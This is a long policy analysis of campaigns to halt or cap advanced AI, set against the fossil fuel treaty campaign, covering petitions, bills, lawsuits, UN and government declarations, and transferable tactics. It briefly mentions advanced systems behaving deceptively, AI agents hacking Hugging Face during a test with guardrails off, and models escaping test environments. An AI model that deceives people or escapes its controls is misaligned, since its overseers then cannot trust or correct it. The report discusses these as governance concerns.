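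Scholars who study norms expect a treaty to have effects well before that. Fergus Green, a political scientist, argued in his 2018 article *Anti-fossil fuel norms* that rules against specific activities, such as opening a coal mine, can spread between countries much as earlier moral prohibitions did, because they are simple and anyone can see who is breaking them. A government outside the treaty may then face more criticism from allies over a new oil field, or find that more banks refuse to lend for it. The World Court's 2025 opinion on climate change could help. Although the opinion is not binding, the court accepted that licensing, subsidising or producing fossil fuels can put a state in breach of international law, and a treaty could spell out what that means.

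Even by this more hopeful account, the bloc is still small. In their influential 1998 work on how norms spread, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink found that a norm rarely takes off before about a third of the world's states have adopted it. With 193 UN members, that means roughly 64 governments, more than twice the bloc's present size. They added that some states matter more than others because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. For the landmine ban, these included countries that made the weapons, such as Britain and France, which came to support the ban in 1997. Colombia was the bloc's nearest equivalent to these producers.

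### What would settle the argument?

The two camps predict different behaviour, so a treaty, or even a mandate, would provide evidence. If the norm scholars are right, once the treaty exists, some producers outside it should start to refuse licences or struggle to finance new fields. If the distributive account is right, those producers will carry on until demand falls, and members that discover valuable reserves will leave or ask for exemptions.

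A drop in drilling would not be enough to decide between them, because cheap solar panels and electric cars could also cause one. A fairer test would compare producers with similar costs and customers, some under heavy pressure from treaty members and some not, and look at their licensing decisions before and after. The strongest evidence for the norm account would be a government turning down a profitable new field while oil prices were high and citing the treaty as a reason.

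The negotiations will give early clues about whether the treaty can combine broad membership with deep cuts. If the draft gets weaker each time a larger producer joins, choosing between the two is as hard as the pessimists think. If South Africa or Brazil accepts a ban on new projects in return for debt relief, the difficulty depends partly on how much financial support producers are offered.

Kenya could be the first test of the norm, since it belongs to the bloc and has an oil field nearly ready to open. If it opens the field, in Turkana, and no other member complains, the norm is not yet strong enough to restrain the governments that support it.

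## What support have AI restraint campaigns gathered so far?

Campaigns to halt, ban or cap the most advanced AI have probably collected more than 100,000 signatures, found sponsors for bills in Britain and the United States, and gone to court in California. Many governments also want more control over AI, but of a different kind. In autumn 2026, leaders from twenty countries asked for mandatory testing and common standards, and the UN secretary-general asked for a global framework to manage risks, but neither request would by itself stop a company from training its next model.

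### Two letters with different demands

The signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched on 22 September 2025, urged governments to agree on enforceable international limits for AI by the end of 2026. *Global Call for Binding AI Red Lines by 2026* lists three organisers: the French AI safety centre CeSIA, the think tank The Future Society, and the Berkeley research centre CHAI. It reports support from over 70 organisations and more than 200 prominent signatories, including ten Nobel laureates.

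The signatories of the call for AI red lines include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers behind modern AI, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, according to CADE Project's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*. Others have worked for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company Baidu, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*.

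A "red line" here is something no AI system may do, or nobody may do with one. Proposed red lines include giving AI direct control of nuclear weapons, letting it kill autonomously and using it for mass surveillance. A company could observe all of these bans and still train a much more capable model, so the call mostly limits what people do with AI, not how powerful it becomes. The call's deadline is about to pass, and in late November 2026 the UN secretary-general was still asking governments to begin discussions.

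The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched a month after the Red Lines call, goes much further. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially every cognitive task. The signatories want a prohibition on developing it until most scientists agree that developers will do so safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the work. The one-sentence demand does not specify who would decide when either condition is met.

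Hinton and Bengio also signed this call to ban AI superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, who disagree on most other issues. *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Bloomberg, 2025) names Prince Harry and Meghan among the other early signatories.

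The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters appears to give 134,015 signatures for the statement, while the statement's own site has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō. The larger count is probably more recent, since signature counts rarely fall. Even by that count, the fossil fuel campaign has about eight times as many individual supporters.

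Organised groups have also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several Christian and interfaith bodies, as well as ControlAI and Pause AI, two groups that campaign for a halt. But the institute sums up the declaration as a demand that AI serve humanity, which a teachers' union can support without supporting a ban.

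### Bills in London and Washington

In Britain, ControlAI has worked through sympathetic legislators. On 11 September 2026 it published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on building superintelligence in the UK and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the signatories came from all the main parties and included fifteen former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The signatories make up about one in twenty members of the two houses.

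They support a bill from Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, that would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems. He introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to propose a law. Its first full debate was due on 13 November. The government has said the bill is not the right approach, and backbench bills that ministers oppose almost never get enough parliamentary time to pass.

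Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a tougher bill in Washington on 23 September. It would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before starting development and get approval before releasing anything to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could face up to twenty years in prison, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026).

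The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, modify their own functions or deceive humans. The Red Lines signatories wrote in 2025 that some advanced systems had behaved deceptively, so a strict regulator might find that models already on sale were illegal. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI.

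Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December and plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a National Emergency* (Faisal, 2026). Democrats, who will then control Congress, have promised to regulate AI, but many may prefer a milder law.

On 12 November 2026, the European Parliament passed a resolution by 405 votes to 133 on the use of AI in EU institutions and democratic processes, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). Members asked for human oversight and an international agreement on technologies that affect global security. They also wanted the EU to "scale up European technology", so the vote can hardly be read as support for stopping or reducing AI.

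### Data centres on the ballot

American voters have done more than legislators to obstruct the data-centre industry. On 3 November 2026 they voted against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures would restrict construction, so they could have a more direct effect than the letters cities wrote in support of a fossil fuel treaty.

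But the opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B, a news outlet that covers Black communities. Someone who votes against a data centre because it will raise the price of power may be happy for a company to build it in the next county. Although the votes are good evidence that people don't want data centres nearby, they do little to show that voters want to limit what AI can do. Restraint campaigners could still gain from the votes, because enough local refusals would make computing power scarcer and more expensive.

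### A lawsuit and a pope

On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that the technology might one day destroy humanity. They argue that no other industry is allowed to treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

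Nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta under California's Unfair Competition Law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. A day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

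The plaintiffs have a hard case to make because Congress has passed no law against training a powerful model. They have to show that the companies are breaking some other law or competing unfairly. This statute also requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property. Even a failed suit could be useful to them if it got far enough that the companies had to hand over internal documents about risk.

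One plaintiff, the Alliance for Secure AI, had declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar ban seven weeks earlier. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary. The suit seeks a court order freezing all new models from five companies, which does not seem more measured than the ban. The Alliance may see the suit as a way to win smaller concessions, or it may have changed its mind.

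Pope Leo XIV has brought a great deal of attention to AI restraint. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI, according to Newsweek. On 30 October he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, Catholic World News reported. He added that many of the ethical principles are already known, and that the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, to apply them. In these remarks he supported oversight but did not call for a ban. Still, Leo could commit the Holy See to a treaty, unlike the cardinal who praised the fossil fuel proposal.

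### What have governments asked for?

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 world leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

Finland and Norway led the first of that autumn's joint statements, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at any given time. The leaders want companies to test these models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain levels of capability.

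That last idea comes closest to restraint, because states could agree to treat a capability threshold as a cap, but the text commits them only to a meeting.

The list published in Finland shows twenty countries in this group. It has 22 names, but two are Finnish and one is the European Commission's president. Other counts are higher. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and the Commission, and FLI's president counted 22 countries. Kenya is the only signatory known to belong to the fossil fuel bloc. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, did not sign.

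FLI thought this was too little. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for coordination but wanted every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm and halt recursive self-improvement. He also wanted countries to bar companies from their markets if they failed basic safety requirements, which even a country with no AI developer of its own could do.

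France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 leaders of countries and 11 of AI companies. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and the publication of findings that are not sensitive. Companies are to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so each country can choose its own. The declaration sets no common limit on risk, and its stated ambition is to lay the foundations for "safe adoption".

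Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the principles before they can sell in a market. That would give the declaration some force, but the principles concern testing and do not set a cap.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made the broadest appeal on 23 November, at a summit the UN held with Barbados in Bridgetown. He asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). It would cover shared safety measures, testing and transparency. Guterres said the aim was "not to stop innovation or spread fear", but also that AI models cannot develop faster than people's capacity to control their safety, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Taken literally, the second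 remark would justify a pause today, but he did not ask for one. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

The only binding ban the UN Secretary-General requested is on autonomous weapons. The next day he again urged the Security Council to support negotiations on these weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). States have discussed them for years in the same UN forum that failed to ban landmines. A ban would restrict one military use of AI but not the underlying models.

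### The case against restraint

President Trump's objection is about China. He told the General Assembly in September that the United States was well ahead and intended to stay ahead, because "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He also rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. On this view, a country that pauses gives the world's most important technology to its rival. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause unless other countries also agree to one.

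This is a strong argument against pausing alone but a much weaker one against a deal with China. Sanders, Steinhauser and the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna all want Trump to negotiate with Xi Jinping. But the Sanders–Casar bill would start the pause at home before any international ban was in place, so the critics have identified a real risk in the bill.

Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the Security Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Campaigners can quote him, as the plaintiffs in San Francisco quote other executives. But Anthropic is still releasing new models, and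 none of the companies has much reason to stop before the others.

Those who want AI development to continue also point to the benefits a halt would sacrifice. The Paris signatories describe AI as an unprecedented source of economic, scientific and social progress, and even Casar is excited about "medical breakthroughs". A ban on superintelligence alone would leave today's medical and scientific tools in use, but a freeze on all new frontier models would delay any discoveries the next ones could make possible.

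Poorer countries worry instead that they will be left out. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in Bridgetown that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whose company wants to sell AI in the global South, said that AI needed to spread faster, especially there.

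AI models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. A freeze could lock in that gap just after English speakers had got most of what they wanted, unless it exempted smaller models built for those languages. Restraint campaigners should probably take this objection more seriously than the others.

Mottley wanted her small state to have more access to AI, but also more power to refuse it. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, she said it had to be "a condition of the sale".

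### Which rungs are occupied?

Support for stopping or capping AI is concentrated at the bottom of the ladder used for the fossil fuel treaty, while support for testing and oversight reaches higher. The ladder has no separate rung for bills, lawsuits or the votes of individual legislators.

| Rung | Halting, banning or capping advanced AI | Testing and oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Signing a letter | Occupied: apparently 134,015 signatures for a ban on superintelligence | Occupied: the Red Lines call, which would also ban some uses |
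| Passing a council motion | Partly occupied: local votes against data centres, mostly for other reasons | Not the subject of those votes |
| A head of government's call | No call for a halt in the joint statements of autumn 2026 | Occupied: leaders from twenty countries in September |
| Joining a bloc | No bloc for a halt among the groups behind those statements | Partly occupied: the Paris Call, with 18 leaders by late November |
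| Adopting a negotiating mandate | Empty | Empty: Guterres has asked for discussions to begin |
| Ratifying | Empty | Empty for a global framework on frontier models |

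## Which of these choices could an AI restraint campaign copy?

An AI restraint campaign could copy the fossil fuel campaign's small paid team backed by a broad committee, and its plan to negotiate where no state has a veto, with few changes. It should probably drop the name borrowed from the nuclear treaty. The other five choices need bigger changes, mainly because two countries dominate frontier AI, the worst harms people fear from it haven't happened, and many governments want more of it. These conclusions are inferences from the fossil fuel record, since no AI campaign has tried the whole sequence.

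### Is climate a fair comparison?

In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner who spent a summer reading about AI calls the debates "quite familiar" and draws five lessons from them. The essay also describes how the two problems differ. Billions of people and businesses emit greenhouse gases, but only a few companies and perhaps two dozen states matter for frontier AI. Restraint is harder to sell for AI because people claim it could cure cancer, which nobody claimed about fossil fuels. Climate scientists also had years to build a consensus that AI researchers still lack.

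Because frontier AI has so few developers, a limit is easier to enforce, but a coalition of countries without them is much weaker. A deal between the United States and China would cover most frontier development, whereas one among thirty other states might cover almost none. Even the fossil fuel bloc's named members extract only about 1% of the world's coal, oil and gas.

Some writers think such comparisons mislead. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a forum post, estimates how much past protests changed policy, including that they raised the chance of Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops by 30 to 50 percentage points. A commenter replied that AI is "more like railroads" and that none of the post's examples involved companies ready to spend "potentially dozens of billions of dollars on lobbying", or a technology that policymakers saw as uniquely important for competitiveness.

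That objection is weaker against the fossil fuel case, because oil companies lobby heavily and governments treat oil as strategic. But that campaign hasn't beaten those opponents either. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) calls the climate crisis "a stark warning" for AI governance, because governments struggle to act even on a slow problem with fairly clear scientific agreement.

In the United States, the resemblance is also a political disadvantage. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that President Trump told the UN in September that the people who had raised alarms about global warming were "now saying that AI is going to kill us all". AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* recommends alliances in both American parties above all, because environmentalism became more partisan and less effective at passing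 laws. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both support the call to ban superintelligence. A campaign that presented itself as the next climate movement could lose that bipartisan support, so it would do better to copy the methods without the branding.

### The nuclear name

Naming the fossil fuel proposal after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty got it into newspapers and suggested that governments had done something similar before. It helped that the nuclear treaty was turning fifty and that the comparison was still unusual.

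The nuclear comparison is already common in AI governance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the analogy point out that software is harder to detect than uranium, that private companies lead the research, and that AI has had no Hiroshima to unite governments. Hatz replies that even a loose comparison can be useful because it gives researchers concepts, shows them what has failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

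Those benefits matter more to researchers than to a campaign choosing a name. "Non-proliferation" would also sound worse for AI than it did for fossil fuels. Since the nuclear treaty let five countries keep their weapons, the government of Kenya or Barbados could reasonably interpret "AI non-proliferation" as a plan to leave the technology with America and China. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, draw a similar lesson from the Baruch Plan, America's 1946 proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

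The nuclear treaty has still influenced the drafting of AI proposals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to prevent superintelligence, has published a draft agreement with fifteen articles. The first article follows Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). But the draft's main prohibition is closer in substance to the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons, because it forbids every member from building superintelligence.

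The timing is also poor. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs paper *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* describes arms control as "at a low ebb" after the United States left one major missile treaty and Russia suspended its part in another.

An AI campaign should therefore drop the name "non-proliferation". If it wants a precedent, the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons is less famous but fits better. Governments agreed to it before any army had used such weapons in battle, and it applies the same rules to all its members.

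### One short demand

The fossil fuel campaign could make the same request, to support a treaty, of everyone from a village council to a president. Its main aim, no new coal, oil or gas projects, has kept the same meaning since 2020. A new coal mine is easy to recognise, and the definition doesn't need updating every year.

That stability is hard to get in AI. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht gives two examples of demands that would have aged badly: a pause at the level of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, and a limit on training runs above 10^25 operations. He argues that the useful policies keep changing as the technology does, but members of a popular movement become attached to specific demands and may see any change as betrayal.

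The AI campaigns have tried to avoid this by leaving out the details. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* endorse no particular red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats, so a government can support the call without knowing what it would have to ban. The signatories wanted the agreement to build on existing frameworks and voluntary company commitments, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025).

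A ban on superintelligence is clearer, but it is hard to define which activities it should prohibit. The draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book calling for such a ban, also covers activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, because nobody knows which step would produce it. That phrase could cover much ordinary research, depending on who interprets it.

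*Notes from the other existential risk* describes how many people came to see 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, though scientists had never described it that way. When 2024 became the first full year above that level, climate campaigners had to explain that they had not already lost. An AI campaign organised around the arrival of "superintelligence" could have the same problem if companies and researchers disagreed about whether it had arrived.

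The best solution is probably to keep the demand fixed and let the technical thresholds change. A campaign could ask that nobody train a more capable frontier model without an international licence, and leave the thresholds to an annex. The Montreal Protocol on ozone works somewhat like this. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the schedule for a chemical they already control, without ratifying a new treaty. This approach would at least let a city council and a foreign ministry support the same wording for several years, though it wouldn't fully answer Leicht, because a future regulator might need to control something other than training.

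### A small team with many partners

Berman's award paid for a core team, and the steering committee connected that team to climate groups, Indigenous networks, churches and lawyers. This worked because those organisations already had members and campaigns of their own. For example, people were resisting fracking in their towns before anyone asked them to support a treaty.

Opposition to AI is less connected. A Social Change Lab analysis published in Waging Nonviolence (2025) describes it as "disparate and localized". The analysis, from a group that studies protest movements, wrongly attributes San Francisco's ban on facial recognition to anger over the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom a computer had misidentified. The city passed its ban in May 2019, and police arrested Williams in January 2020. The broader description still seems fair. Transformer's *Will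 AI safety become a mass movement?* credits climate campaigners with rallying "a patchwork of groups" behind a common goal, which AI campaigners have largely yet to do.

Leicht thinks AI safety donors shouldn't try to organise public opposition to AI. He argues that politicians take public concern about AI seriously because it looks genuine. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and he believes it did so partly because senators saw real grassroots opposition. If AI safety donors had organised that opposition, supporters of the moratorium could have called it fake. He also expects respectable policy groups to suffer for any protester who goes too far.

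He would prefer separate organisations with narrow causes, such as Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. The fossil fuel committee was similar, in that Power Shift Africa and the Pacific churches kept their own names, members and priorities while backing the same treaty. A committee of teachers' unions, churches, artists and child-safety groups could support an AI limit in the same way, and several such groups have already signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

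The criticism about money is harder to dismiss. Leicht says that senior US officials already track who funds AI safety work and discount advice linked to its main donors. The fossil fuel campaign depends on a few foundations, and its use of a fiscal sponsor makes its accounts hard to follow. An AI campaign should copy the structure but publish the names of its donors from the start. It should also recruit trade unions and Chinese researchers early, since the fossil fuel committee had no unions and no members from several of the biggest producers.

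### Cities and experts before governments

The fossil fuel campaign spent two years collecting endorsements from city councils, Nobel laureates and scientists before a national government called for a treaty. The endorsements probably helped it win funding and meetings, but there is little sign that the cities persuaded their national governments to join. An AI campaign that followed the same order would also need plenty of time and experts who broadly agree.

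AI campaigners already have the support of famous experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but other researchers disagree about how serious the danger is. The forum commenter who compared AI to railroads thought policymakers would treat AI like ozone-damaging chemicals only after "a clear scientific consensus on the existential threat". Experts might be more useful for settling narrower questions, such as whether a model can escape a test environment, because they can agree on the answers without agreeing on the chance of extinction.

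Public support is easier to find for worries other than AI escaping human control. In an Anthropic survey cited in the climate campaigner's essay, 64% of respondents named job loss and 27% named loss of control, which came last. The campaigner also noticed that the loudest applause at a recent UN meeting on AI governance was for a call about children. Transformer suggests that climate campaigners made a distant problem easier to grasp by tying it to immediate ones such as traffic pollution.

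Health and climate campaigners can work well together against fossil fuels because burning coal causes both asthma and warming, so closing a power station helps with both. Concerns about AI overlap only partly. A chatbot that works as intended can replace a clerk, and a ban on superintelligence would leave it in use. Someone who joined a campaign for that ban to save their job could fairly feel misled. Leicht's worry that popular causes would take over a safety movement is partly about this mismatch. A freeze on new frontier models would address workers' concerns better than a ban on superintelligence, because it would at least slow further automation.

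An AI campaign should still look for local and expert support, but it should approach governments at the same time rather than wait for fifty city councils to endorse it first.

### Who has Tuvalu's standing?

Pacific governments could ask other countries to stop drilling because their own land was at risk and they had done little to cause climate change. They also had decades of experience in climate diplomacy. Ministers signed the Port Vila Call within weeks of two cyclones.

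No state can point to comparable damage from AI that has escaped human control. In September, a new UN science report warned of a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm, Borenstein reported. The closest thing to a warning shot involved a company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. AI agents hacked it during an OpenAI test last summer, and its chief executive later briefed the Security Council. But a company, unlike a member state, can't call for a treaty in the General Assembly.

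Waiting for a worse AI incident would be a bad plan, because people could die and the incident still might not bring change. *Notes from the other existential risk* argues that climate campaigners expected too much from disasters. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 brought no change on the scale of the problem. Drawing on the writer Roman Krznaric, the essay says that rapid change takes a crisis, a disruptive movement and ready ideas. After the Hugging Face hack, some people quickly pointed out that OpenAI had switched off the guardrails for the test, and news coverage moved on.

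Governments can also act before harm occurs, as they did with blinding lasers. But these lasers had few civilian benefits, so governments gave up little by banning them.

An AI campaign could instead look to the states most dependent on systems they can't inspect or switch off. Their complaint would be about power as much as safety. A small country whose hospitals and tax office run on a foreign AI model has good reason to want a say over the next model, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Its moral claim would be weaker than Tuvalu's, but it could make that claim today.

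### Regions, or customers?

The Port Vila Call turned two governments' support into a common position for six. It worked because the ministers drafted it without Australia. The Pacific Islands Forum, which includes Australia, later weakened it.

Neighbouring countries have less in common on AI, because their interests depend more on whether they make chips, host data centres, build models or only buy them. The Netherlands probably has more to discuss with Taiwan than with Portugal about limits on AI hardware. Europe is the main exception, because companies want to sell there and the EU can set conditions for doing so.

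Declarations can also lose support. About sixty countries endorsed the documents from each of the first two summits on responsible military AI, in 2023 and 2024. Only 35 endorsed the latest one, and neither the United States nor China was among them, according to CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. These documents mostly contained common-sense promises, such as using AI within the laws of war. If governments stop endorsing even those, an AI campaign can't assume its list of supporters will only grow.

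A useful adaptation would be a joint declaration by countries of their terms for buying frontier models, such as independent tests, access for inspectors and a way to shut a system off. The campaign should settle the wording before it brings in any government that hosts a leading developer.

### Is there a Colombia for AI?

When Colombia joined, it became harder to dismiss the bloc backing the treaty as a group of countries with nothing to lose. Colombia had reason to join because its customers might stop buying coal anyway, and cutting production would cost it less if rivals cut too. President Petro could endorse a treaty on his own authority. That let Colombia join quickly, but it also let the country leave the Santa Marta coalition almost as quickly after he left office.

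The economic half of this doesn't apply well to AI. Demand for AI is growing, and a company that stops first may lose its customers for good. A model developer of Colombia's relative size would also give the campaign little practical leverage. If France's Mistral stopped training new models, it would have little effect on the leading developers in California and Hangzhou.

An AI campaign should look for states that control something the leading developers need. Hatz describes proposals to regulate advanced chips roughly as governments regulate uranium, because chips are physical objects and few companies make them. Recruiting a country with control over that supply chain would be much harder than recruiting Colombia, but it would directly affect production. Colombia's change of government is also a reason for the campaign to ask states to pass laws as well as make speeches.

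An AI restraint campaign shouldn't write off the two largest producers either. The organisers of the Santa Marta conference did not invite China or the United States. The climate campaigner's essay describes writing off China as a mistake the climate movement made. China helped cause the 2009 Copenhagen climate talks to fail and is still the largest emitter, but it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels.

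### A venue without a veto

The countries seeking a fossil fuel treaty want to negotiate outside the UN climate talks to escape the consensus rule. Inter Press Service reported that COP31 ended without an overarching agreement because the parties could not reach consensus. States also negotiated the landmine ban in a separate process, and that treaty did some good without the great powers because its members could destroy their own mines.

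The closest AI equivalent is the talks on autonomous weapons, held in the same consensus forum that failed to ban landmines. After more than ten years, experts there agree on core principles, including human responsibility for decisions to use such weapons, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Whether to write new rules is still disputed. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that the major military powers are losing interest, and urges middle powers to keep pressing. No forum for frontier AI has been deadlocked for so long. But Guterres has asked for a global framework within a year, and if governments negotiate it by consensus, the United States alone could block it.

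*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by MIRI researchers, proposes beginning with the opposite group of countries. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of the council that runs it. The council could later admit other states with power over AI development. If both governments want an effective limit, starting with them is probably the faster way to get one. Trump has rejected international control of AI, so the plan cannot begin at present.

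Just Security is blunter about the alternative and says middle powers "have little control" over the most extreme risk from AI. A treaty between countries that don't train frontier models would accomplish little if it only forbade them to start. They would also need to restrict what they buy from and sell to countries that stay out, as members of the Montreal Protocol did.

An AI campaign should therefore copy the choice of venue, but include trade measures from the start and make it possible for both superpowers to join.

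### What could the coalition offer?

The fossil fuel campaign tells poorer countries that a treaty would help pay for their transition, though nobody has yet agreed to provide the money. Countries without frontier AI developers would want something different, because they have no equivalent of oil income to replace but don't want to miss out. Borenstein found many governments at the UN worried about being left behind while America and China race.

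Middle powers' own advisers are telling them much the same. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that countries such as Britain and Canada should stop chasing the most powerful models and spread good ones through their economies and armed forces. That fits fairly well with a cap on frontier training, since models "near the front of the pack" would be enough for most uses. According to The Logic, Bengio has said that Canada is too small to have influence alone and that middle powers should work together on rules, but also that they can still compete at the frontier. A coalition built partly to help its members catch up would struggle to ask everyone to stop.

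The literature on nuclear precedents describes two offers that could give a poorer country a reason to join. "Chips for Peace", which Hatz describes, borrows from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict non-members' access to key inputs. Another proposal, "NPT+", would allow a limited spread of advanced AI alongside rules for its use and a system for sharing benefits. But somebody would have to supply the chips or models, and most suppliers are currently American companies that the coalition would be trying to restrain. The fossil fuel bloc has the same problem with its proposed fund, because the rich countries that could pay for it haven't joined.

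The coalition can offer bargaining power without American help. Prime Minister Mottley of Barbados wants a shutdown switch to be a condition of buying AI. A company can refuse Barbados, but would find it harder to refuse a group that included the EU.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes going much further. Members would control exports of AI hardware and software, restrict AI services from countries outside the agreement, and impose heavier penalties as those countries crossed agreed red lines. The agreement would take effect only once its members had 20% of the world's economy and 20% of its people, so a small state could join before then without immediately angering a superpower.

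That threshold is high but plausible. On rough 2024 figures, the EU and India together have about 21% of the world's GDP and 23% of its population, so they could reach it by themselves. After six years of recruiting, the fossil fuel bloc's named members have about 6% of the world's population and little more than 1% of its GDP.

The proposal would treat some AI research as an imminent threat "tantamount to an armed attack", which would allow members to claim a right of self-defence in extreme cases. Few governments would sign something that might commit them to a confrontation with a nuclear power. The milder penalties would also hurt the members imposing them, because a country that blocks foreign AI services loses access to the best models, which many members want. According to the proposal itself, even complete economic isolation might fail once a superpower believes that superintelligence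 is close.

A more modest coalition could keep today's models available and apply its conditions only to more capable ones. It would then ask members to give up future benefits that nobody can yet measure, instead of tools their hospitals already use.

### If Barbados and the Netherlands led

If a campaign wanted countries to play the roles of Vanuatu and Colombia by the end of 2027, Barbados seems the best candidate for Vanuatu's. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, hosted November's AI summit with the UN, and since 2022 she has led much larger countries in pushing to change how the World Bank and the IMF lend. Barbados also has no frontier AI company to protect. Mottley could say that small states shouldn't have to depend on machines they can't turn off, and ask for a halt on more capable models until they can turn them off.

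Kenya could be an early second supporter, as Tuvalu was for the fossil fuel treaty. It signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models and belongs to the fossil fuel treaty bloc. Kenyan workers also have a documented grievance, since some earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual text to help make ChatGPT safer. That labour abuse doesn't show that future models will escape control, though.

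Finland has done more than either country to organise governments on AI. But its president, Alexander Stubb, told the UN that countries could "compete, cooperate or slow down" and that he preferred cooperation. Finland is also rich, so African and Caribbean governments might be slower to trust its reasons for limiting their access.

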